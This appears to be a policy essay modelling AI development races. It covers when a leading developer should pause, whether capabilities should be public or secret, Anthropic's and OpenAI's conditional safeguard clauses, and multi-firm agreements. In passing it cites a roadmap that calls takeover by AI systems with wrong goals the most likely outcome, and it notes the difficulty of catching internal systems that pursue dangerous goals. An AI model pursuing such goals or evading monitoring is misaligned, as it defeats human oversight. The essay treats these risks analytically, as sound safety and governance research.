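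A pause could achieve more if the leader used it to speed up safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen argue this in a roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments could slow AI development. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary, they assume that a responsible company is in front, that competitors will overtake it within one to 12 months if it stops, and that its managers will accept costly delays to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

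Greenblatt and Larsen advise this company to keep developing until its AI systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research. It should then stop increasing their general capabilities and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Once they are, the company should let them manage further development. It should save some of its lead so that the AI systems can also proceed carefully.

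When to pause depends on how much safety progress each month of delay produces. More capable AI systems can do more safety research, and researchers can study the risky systems directly, so a month of delay should produce more late in the race than early on. If AI systems tripled the speed of safety work during the six-month pause, the threshold would rise by nine months' worth of racing instead of three. But pausing later means the company continues through a dangerous period first. According to the summary, the plan assumes the company can keep the risk in that period fairly low by monitoring and restricting its systems.

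Greenblatt and Larsen would have the leader pause earlier in some circumstances. A company with a very large lead could stop sooner and still have enough time left later. It might also have to stop before reaching its target if it could not control more capable systems. If a competitor was advancing mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the leader would lose almost nothing by slowing down early, because the competitor would slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's model omits this last possibility because it assumes the laggard can always race at full speed by itself, so it may overstate what a poorly protected leader loses by waiting.

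The roadmap is a rough draft, and it says that a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it. It also predicts that companies will in practice do something much less reasonable. It argues that a leader should use its limited time as well as it can, without claiming that the time would be enough.

### If the next leader is less careful

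The main objection to a leader slowing down is Anthropic's argument that if one company paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. According to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company gave a similar warning in June 2026, although it thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good. An article in Lawfare also argues that a lone pause would accomplish little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

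Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot test this objection, because danger in the model depends only on the capability of the most advanced system, whoever built it. A careful leader and a careless one at the same level create the same risk. As in the one-shot race, a laggard's system in the model is also harmless until it takes the lead.

Now suppose Birch's safety work is so poor that its systems become dangerous at a capability level 0.2 below Alder's threshold. If Alder waits at its own threshold, Birch becomes dangerous before it catches up. When they are level, Alder is still safe but Birch is 0.2 above the level it can handle. Alder has given up its lead without gaining the safe period that was supposed to follow. For the exchange to work, Birch has to catch up in safeguards as well as capability, which a match-up clause could require.

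Greenblatt and Larsen discuss a more extreme option, in which the leader stops improving its AI systems, lets others overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that the new leader can use. Stopping would also be a sacrifice that signals to governments and competitors that the danger is serious. One obvious objection is that competitors might not use the research. The roadmap takes this objection seriously but warns that companies could use it to justify what they already want to do. It also considers the option politically unrealistic, because chief executives will push to stay ahead.

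Whether competitors use the research depends partly on how much time and money the new methods require. If they require little of either, competitors have good reason to adopt them, and a leader can make the whole field safer by sharing its work. If the methods slow development considerably, a company that is racing hard will probably ignore them.

Fudenberg and Koh's analysis offers the overtaken company some reassurance, because a disaster would also end the new leader's profits, giving it its own reason to be careful. They use this to show that, under some conditions, a firm that pauses alone can count on doing better than it would in a race. This protection depends on the new leader recognising the danger, because a company that thinks its system is safe has no reason to slow down, however much it stands to lose.

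The AI Futures Project does not recommend relying on one responsible leader. *AI 2040* proposes that the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had an ending in which developers paused unilaterally at the last minute to make their systems safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2040*, called that a "terrifying path" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, compares it to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

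Anthropic's conditions for a credible slowdown are similarly demanding. Quartz (2026) reports that several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm always sees exactly how capable the other is, so verification is automatic.

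## What developers know about each other's capabilities

Real developers can test their rivals' released systems but can't see the ones still in development. To examine how such knowledge affects the one-shot race, Armstrong and colleagues solved it under three conditions: no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own; each knows only its own; or each knows everyone's. The rule that the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity assumes the third condition.

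The table shows the chance of disaster with two developers, calculated from the paper's formulas. The higher μ (the maximum capability) is, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, safety is highest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Each then has an even chance of winning. If a developer cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, but its system becomes more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(2*e*), which is 0.75 when enmity *e* is 1 and μ is 1.5. Every developer makes the same choice, because none can tell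 that it is weak or that a rival is close.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that a scenario in which developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' was close to reality, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this scenario as a lower bound on what a developer could know. A developer that tests its own models can't easily forget the results, so in practice it chooses between hiding its capabilities from rivals and revealing them.

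### Who skimps in each condition

A developer that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. A strong developer will probably win even if it takes precautions, while a weak one has little chance unless it cuts them. When everyone knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on how far ahead it is, and it takes fewer precautions when the laggard is close behind.

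Here is what this means for Alder and Birch, with an enmity of 0.8:

| Alder's capability | Birch's capability | Alder's safety if capabilities are secret | Alder's safety if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Alder wins in each case. When both developers are strong and closely matched, openness halves Alder's safety. When both are weak, openness helps a little. When Alder is far ahead, openness lets it take complete precautions.

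Whether secrecy or openness is safer on average depends partly on μ, which measures how widely capabilities vary. The risk under secrecy comes from a weak winner, which requires both developers to be weak, so its probability is inversely proportional to the square of μ. Under openness, the risk comes from a close race, which requires only that the two have similar capabilities, so its probability is inversely proportional to μ itself. With an enmity of 0.8, raising μ from 5 to 10 cuts the risk from about 4% to 1% under secrecy, but only from 15% to 8% under openness.

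If μ is low, both developers are always weak, so both skimp on safety under secrecy. The winner's capability then averages two-thirds of μ, and the gap averages one-third. The average safety level is the winner's average capability divided by 1 + *e* under secrecy, and the average gap divided by *e* under openness. At an enmity of 1, the two levels are equal. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety under openness but raises the winner's by only a third under secrecy, which is why openness is safer in the last row of the first table. At an enmity of 0.5, secrecy becomes safer once μ exceeds about 1.67.

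### When a small lead is not decisive

These results assume that the developer with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck and find that it weakens the case for secrecy. With a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if their decisiveness parameter, *m*, is above about 6. At that value, a developer that scores 0.2 more than its rival wins about 77% of the time.

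As luck becomes more important, two developers that know they are closely matched gain less from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, a weak developer still doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, and its behaviour changes more slowly. Total ignorance remains at least as safe as secrecy however much luck matters.

The difference between secrecy and openness can also be very small. With the same μ and enmity, but in a race that the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both secrecy and openness, compared with 20% under ignorance. Anyone arguing for hiding capabilities would therefore need some confidence about how much capabilities vary, how hostile developers are and how predictable the race is.

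Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed that it was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite programme and launched four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it. South Africa's rivals might not have raced even if they had known about the weapons.

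### Hidden progress before a release

Secrecy causes a different problem once developers can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model to firms that hide a new system until they deploy it, after a fixed lag *L*. The system brings in profit and creates danger only after deployment. Each firm paces until it sees its rival do something inconsistent with pacing, then races forever.

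A defector can therefore race unseen for the length of the lag, *L*. In that time it advances by *L*, while its rival, still pacing, advances by *gL*, where *g* is the pacing speed as a fraction of top speed. When the rival notices, the defector leads by *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can start racing, but it can't close the gap, because both firms are now moving at top speed. If pacing is half of top speed and the lag is three months, the lead is six weeks of racing progress, the same length as the delay that Amodei announced in November.

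The effective hazard determines whether the hidden lead is worth the danger. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace permanently, whatever the lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag because the danger alone deters a defector. Between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only up to a critical lag.

The table applies their formula to the earlier example, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard here is constant above the safety threshold because the result between the cutoffs requires an upper limit on the hazard.

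| Hazard | Critical lag | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.9, the value of racing is 0.345 if the rival responds at once and rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows. It exceeds the value of pacing, 0.4, once the lag is longer than 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, racing is much less dangerous for the firms, so even a short lag is enough to break the agreement. Prompt information therefore matters most to firms that consider the danger moderate.

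Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it, perhaps through an outside evaluator that works inside the company. They cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's review of Anthropic's data from the summer shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders examine private figures. For a match-down clause, rivals would need such findings about every competitor, and soon enough to respond.

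### Waiting for news that a rival has stopped

Faster information doesn't always help if firms doubt that their rivals will ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop at full speed until they stop permanently. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped after a random delay. Until then, it can't tell whether the rival is still developing or has already stopped.

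If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, endless racing becomes an equilibrium. A firm that stops alone loses ground while its rival keeps creating danger for both. In the main example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and endless racing is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though each firm would still prefer to stop second. The second firm to stop gains only the progress it makes before it learns of the other's stop, so a short delay gives each firm little reason to hold out.

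A delay of 15 units is very long when disaster usually arrives within one, so slow news would do limited harm in this example if each firm knew that the other was sensible. The greater problem is trust, because Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns.

Firms can then both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an agreed date, a firm is tempted to keep racing until it hears that its rival has stopped, and faster news adds to this temptation because the firm loses less by waiting. But faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a sensible rival will follow sooner.

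In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

| Average delay before news arrives | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Stopping on an agreed date and endless racing are both equilibria |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 units | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Stopping first is worthwhile, so an endless race between willing firms is less likely |

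As monitoring gets faster, it can thus destroy an agreement before it is fast enough to support a better one. In this example, that happens only when the chance that a rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. The percentages are so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. Firms that trusted each other more would not lose from faster monitoring in this way.

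Fudenberg and Koh also assume that stopping is permanent, and note that their results would change if firms could resume. The example still matters for match-up clauses, because a developer that promises to act only after it has strong evidence about its competitors is waiting for confirmation. If every developer makes that promise, better verification won't help until one of them adopts strong safeguards first, as Anthropic's lead-conditional clause calls for a leader to do.

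Public statements give some grounds for trust. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis, who was asked at the January 2026 meeting of the World Economic Forum whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

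### Capabilities and conduct

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the one-shot race, knowing the gap lets a closely chased leader cut its safety by exactly as much as it needs to. Neither side can respond to what the other does, so the information can't deter them. In the pacing model, each firm restrains itself because its rival would notice if it didn't, so a conditional promise can work only if someone can check whether the condition is met.

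With Alder at 0.9 and Birch at 0.7, the chance of disaster is 50% if their capabilities are secret and 75% if they are public with no clause. If a match-down clause works perfectly, the chance is zero. Assuming the clause can't work under secrecy, openness lowers the risk as long as the clause has more than a one-in-three chance of working. In the other two pairs, openness is safer than secrecy even without a clause.

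Developers may also be able to share information about their safeguards without revealing their capabilities. Match-up and match-down clauses depend mainly on what safeguards a rival uses, so an evaluator could confirm that Birch has kept its safeguards without revealing how capable its next model is. That would reduce Alder's fear that Birch is about to weaken its safeguards, which is why Alder skimps on its own. This is harder with a lead-conditional clause, because its condition is the capability gap itself. The leader learns how close its rivals are from the same evidence that triggers or ends its duty.

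### What public tests show about the gap

Developers can learn something about the gap between them from public benchmarks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many of these standard tests into a single scale. On 11 November 2026, two days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave the model a record score of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point lead is worth about four months.

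Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed OpenAI's newer model roughly level with it at the top of the index. OpenAI can't have closed a four-month gap in eight days, so it must already have built most of GPT-6.2 Astra while the index showed it well behind. A comparison of released models therefore partly measures who released a model most recently.

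The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers almost 7 points, or about six months of progress at the recent rate. Some errors may cancel when two models take the same tests, but a 5-point lead is still not much larger than the uncertainty.

Revisions to a model's benchmark score can matter as much as the gap between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By November, Epoch AI put the same model at 169, a 3-point change that was larger than its original lead.

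There may be no single leader. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test of 11 specialised fields, in which GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Anthropic's clauses about delay apply to automated AI research, and a company could lead a general index while trailing in that area.

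Open-weight models are easier to examine because anyone can download them, but the best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. Even a complete copy of a released model doesn't show what its developer is training now.

Developers sometimes give outsiders access to a model before releasing it. Anthropic shared Claude Fable 5 early with Artificial Analysis, a testing company, which measured it before the public could use it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Early access can reduce the deployment lag a little, but the developer decides who gets it and when, and competitors still don't learn about models in training.

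### Meeting the clauses' evidence conditions

Anthropic's lead-conditional clause requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Public scores can't provide that evidence, because Anthropic would need to know what its competitors had built but not released, what they were training, and how much of their own research those systems could do.

Even full access might not settle the question, as it didn't when METR examined Anthropic's private figures. Anthropic would have much less information about other developers.

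The condition is harder to meet because it requires evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic were 90% sure about each of four competitors, and its errors about them were independent, it would be only 66% sure about all four. Anthropic doesn't say what level of confidence would count as clear evidence.

The match-up clause for strong competitors has a different difficulty. It depends on safeguards, which are hard to verify from outside. Testers can show that a released model's filters are weak by getting past them, but even many failed attempts don't prove that the filters are strong. They also can't show that spies would fail to steal the weights, that senior employees couldn't misuse the model, or that the company would catch an internal system pursuing dangerous goals.

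This makes OpenAI's permission to loosen its safeguards easier to trigger than Anthropic's duty to strengthen its own. OpenAI needs to confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable protection, and outsiders can test a released system. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every relevant competitor is safe, including those whose models are still internal. But a detailed publication about one competitor's better filter might be enough to trigger Anthropic's general upleveling clause.

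If the evidence remains unclear, OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its full safeguards, which protects the public, while Anthropic's clause does not require it to delay.

### Who can exploit doubt

A leading developer could deny that it has a lead, and under Anthropic's clause it wouldn't have to prove that a rival was close. It could point to a competitor's unreleased model and say the evidence of its own lead was not clear.

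Such a denial would be awkward if the leader were telling customers and investors that it was far ahead. But it could still be honest, because a product can lead on public tests while a rival has something better in development. A leader could cite the events of November 2026 as a good example.

A trailing developer could use doubt about its rivals' safeguards to avoid the duty to match them. It might claim that the rivals were unsafe, but under wording like Anthropic's it would only have to say that it couldn't tell. A careful leader could remove the doubt about its own safeguards by publishing evidence or inviting an evaluator in, but the trailing developer could still point to any other relevant competitor that kept its safeguards secret.

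Developers can also create doubt. The next table gives an illustrative calculation based on the earlier race, with an enmity of 0.8 and a true gap of 0.2. Birch knows the true gap, but Alder may be wrong about it and assumes that Birch shares its estimate.

| Gap Alder believes in | Alder's safety | Winner | Birch's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | Alder | 0.025 | 87.5% |
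| 0.2 (true) | 0.25 | Alder | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | Birch | Almost 0.175 | Just over 82.5% |

If Birch exaggerates its progress, it frightens Alder into taking fewer precautions, but Birch still loses. If Birch hides some of its progress, Alder becomes more careful and Birch can overtake it. Both deceptions raise the chance of disaster, but only hiding progress benefits Birch. Outside the model, a company that needs investors may also have good reasons to exaggerate.

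Exaggerating one's capabilities can backfire, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would accept that it was behind. Instead, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Americans believed the threat and hurried to catch up. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

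Anthropic has a fair reason to require clear evidence that its competitors are behind before it delays, because a competitor that looked weaker than it was could encourage a leader to wait and then overtake it. But a high standard of evidence also makes it easy for a leader to avoid its duty to delay, and trailing developers, who could supply the evidence, have little reason to disclose how far behind they are.

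An evaluator with access to every company could report whether the leader's nearest rival was more than, say, six months behind, without giving details of anyone's models. The leader would then know when it had time to wait. But it would also learn when a rival was close, even if the evaluator reported only large leads, because it could infer this from the absence of a report.

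## Agreements that must cover several laggards

Most of the races so far had one leader and one laggard. A real leader usually has several companies trailing it, and a promise from one of them does not restrain the others.

A third invented developer, Cedar, is 0.3 behind Alder. Alder still leads Birch by 0.2, and enmity is still 0.8. The nearest developer that might still cut its safeguards limits how careful Alder can be.

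| Who makes a believable promise of complete safety | Alder's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | 75% |
| Cedar | 0.25 | 75% |
| Birch | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Birch and Cedar | 1 | 0% |

Cedar's promise achieves nothing by itself, because Birch is the closer threat. Birch's promise helps a little, but most of the benefit arrives only when both have promised. Birch has less reason to promise first than it would as the only rival, because its payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.075 instead of to 0.2.

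Distance matters as much as numbers, though. If Cedar were at least 0.8 behind, Birch's promise would be enough and nobody would need Cedar's.

### How the number of developers changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solved their one-shot race for any number of developers. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 0.8, and μ is again the maximum capability.

| μ | Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
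|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.2% | 18% |

When everyone knows all the capabilities, adding developers always increases the danger. The leader's safety depends on its distance from the runner-up, and the average distance shrinks as developers are added, from a third of μ with two developers to a sixth of μ with five.

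The exception is when each developer knows only its own capability and μ is high. Developers then take fewer precautions as the field grows. One with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5 against one rival and 0.21 against four. But only weak developers skimp on safety, and a weak developer rarely beats four others. With μ at 10, the chance that the winner is weak enough to skimp is 3.2% with two developers and 1.3% with five.

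This exception disappears with more developers. With μ at 5, going from two developers to three lowers the risk from 4.3% to 3.5%, but going to five raises it to 7%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting groups up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new groups didn't remember each other's capabilities.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

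In that model, each new developer brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources, such as computing power and skilled staff, among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

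They also find that above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The critical size also determines what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but when there are few firms the extra resources can make it safer, because each firm can also put more into safety. When there are many firms, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power without knowing whether the number of firms was above or below the critical size could therefore make AGI less safe.

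Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about promises. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms.

### What a month's delay has to achieve

Gan reaches a less hopeful conclusion about a single firm's promise. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. If they avoid a catastrophe that would ruin them all, one developer wins a commercial prize.

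Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, so a month's delay usually lowers the total hazard (the monthly risks added together). Gan asks how large this reduction has to be before a developer accepts the delay. With three equal developers, the calculation goes as follows:

- If only one developer delays, the industry gets a third of the reduction it would get if all three did.
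- The developer that delays gives up 0.25% of its expected value because its profits come later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize.
- A third of the reduction must therefore be worth at least 2.75%, so the full reduction must be at least 8.3%.

In general the hurdle is *N*r + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. At Gan's κ of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

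Under a common rule, all three companies delay together. None loses ground to the others and they count the whole reduction in hazard, so the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25%. A month of delay that cut the hazard by 1% would be well worthwhile for the three as a group, but not for any one of them acting alone.

| Arrangement | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
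|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule almost stops capability research and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. Gan chose this rule to maximise the companies' joint value, without counting anyone else's losses. If the companies could accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

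These calculations assume that the industry's total hazard doesn't rise merely because there are more developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard, developers may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and fitted κ so that three racing developers would choose to use half their computing power for research. The 8.3% hurdle follows largely from that choice. When he lowers the risk of a full-speed race to 25%, the hurdle falls to 1.7%, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. His model also has no leader or laggard at the start, because the developers are identical, and no developer can respond to another's defection, because their research shares are fixed.

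### One developer's restraint

In Gan's calculation, if one developer alone slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint, with the lone developer cutting research to 5% or 10% of its computing power, also achieves less than a third of the common rule's benefit.

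The next table uses Gan's formulas to work out what each developer would get, with the payoff from racing set at 100.

| What happens | The developer that acts differently | Each of the others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 100 | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace | 79 | 212 | 57% |
| All three follow the rule | – | 332 | 6% |
| One breaks the rule by raising research to 5% | 568 | 168 | 19% |

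A developer that slows alone loses about a fifth of its expected value and more than doubles that of its rivals. It becomes a distant laggard, with about a 1% chance of winning the prize. If all three follow the rule, each gets more than three times what it gets from racing. But any one of them could do much better by breaking the rule, so the three-player case is also a prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals don't always slow down when one developer does. If that developer falls back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But they also have fewer serious competitors, so each month they gain by moving faster raises their chance of winning by more.

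For small changes from an equal race, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a losing developer keeps. This is always true with two developers, but the prize must be more than three times as large with three developers, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. A leader that hopes to set an example can therefore expect a better response from one rival than from several. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more optimistic result comes from a different model, in which firms trade speed directly against safety, so the disagreement probably comes more from the models' assumptions than from any evidence about companies.

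### Better safeguards and faster racing

Match-up clauses mostly require better safeguards, but Gan's model suggests a limit to what safeguards can achieve while each developer is free to choose its speed. If every developer has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing becomes less dangerous, so developers race harder. They put the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the same safety requirement were combined with a common rule on research.

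Discoveries that make safety research more productive have a similar effect. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers did not change their speed. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

The public still gains in both cases. But a developer that has met its duty to match safeguards could give up part of the added safety to go faster, and Anthropic's clause for strong competitors does not prevent this once Anthropic has matched them.

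### How one laggard can cancel everyone's duty

Anthropic's duty to match its competitors no longer applies if even one of them is careless, whether or not that developer has agreed to anything. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that one will be careless, and the more likely it is that OpenAI will be able to use its match-down clause.

In the last table, a developer that broke the common rule raised the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 19%. If the other two decided that this released them from the rule and went back to racing, the chance would be 75%, so most of the danger would come from their response to the breach.

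Threatening to cancel the duty after a breach may still be worthwhile, because if all three companies know that one breach will restart the race, each has a reason not to commit it. The threat deters a company that is inside the agreement and values it, but not an outsider that never expected to benefit or a company that has already decided to race. In those cases, cancelling the duty gives up the careful companies' restraint without deterring anyone.

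Dropping the rule entirely may not be in the careful companies' interest either. In the same calculation, the two that keep the rule get 168 each, compared with 100 if everyone races. Each would be tempted to speed up somewhat, but they would not want to return to a full race together. A clause could reflect this by reducing a developer's duty in proportion to the danger that outsiders add, instead of removing the duty when the first outsider appears.

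### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Developers that publish their models' weights are the most likely to cancel such a duty. Once people can download a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or stop them from training away its refusals. Even a careful developer would then find it very hard to make the strong argument about catastrophic risk that Anthropic's clause requires.

It helps that the best open-weight models are some months behind. Suppose the nearest open-weight developer will reach the relevant threshold eight months after the leaders, and a clause defines "soon" as within three months. The leaders could then have to match each other's safeguards for five months, until the open-weight developer was close enough to the threshold to end that duty. They would have to do their most important safety work in those five months.

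Gan finds that openness could in principle work as well as a common rule. If every developer published every capability finding at once, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research, so all of them would choose the coordinated pace. Existing open-weight releases fall far short of this because they come after a delay that gives the publisher a head start, and because developers keep much of their research private. A company that publishes weights while its rivals publish nothing gives them free help and barely reduces the competition.

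Chinese developers raise a different problem because an agreement among American companies does not cover them. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), from The AI Daily Brief, reports that critics call the American pacing proposals naive about China. Gan's model includes only domestic developers, so it can't be used to assess this objection, though he notes that open publication would also help foreign rivals.

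In the one-shot race, whether an agreement must cover outsiders depends on how far behind they are. If complete precautions take ten months and enmity is 0.8, the members can ignore anyone more than eight months behind. At an enmity of 1, which may be more realistic between rival states, the figure is ten months. An agreement among the leaders could therefore start without Chinese companies if they were that far behind. But the members' lead would shrink as they delayed, so they would have to bring the outsiders in before it ran out.

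In a June 2026 post quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026), Anthropic said it expected to hold back if its rivals "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. This condition excludes distant laggards, so it is easier to meet than one covering every developer in the world. OpenAI instead said at the time that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

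The most complete solution would bind governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capability but let people keep using current, safe applications. If enough countries joined, the treaty would remove the problem of careless developers outside the agreement, but it would also be the hardest of these arrangements to negotiate.

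### Whom each arrangement binds first

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
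- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of its board.

The Accord treats all six alike, so a laggard has the same duties as a leader, and no company can avoid them by citing a careless rival. But it is voluntary, has no penalties and places no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

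In Gan's model, the Accord can make development safer but doesn't change how much each company gains by speeding up. It might still help with matching clauses, because outside auditors at five major developers would produce much of the evidence that Anthropic needs about its competitors. However, the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so rivals might not see the findings they would need to respond to.

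Calls to pace the frontier seek to control how fast AI is developed. In a statement published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leading and trailing companies can support this request without giving anything up, because it is for the means to slow down later and obliges nobody to do so.

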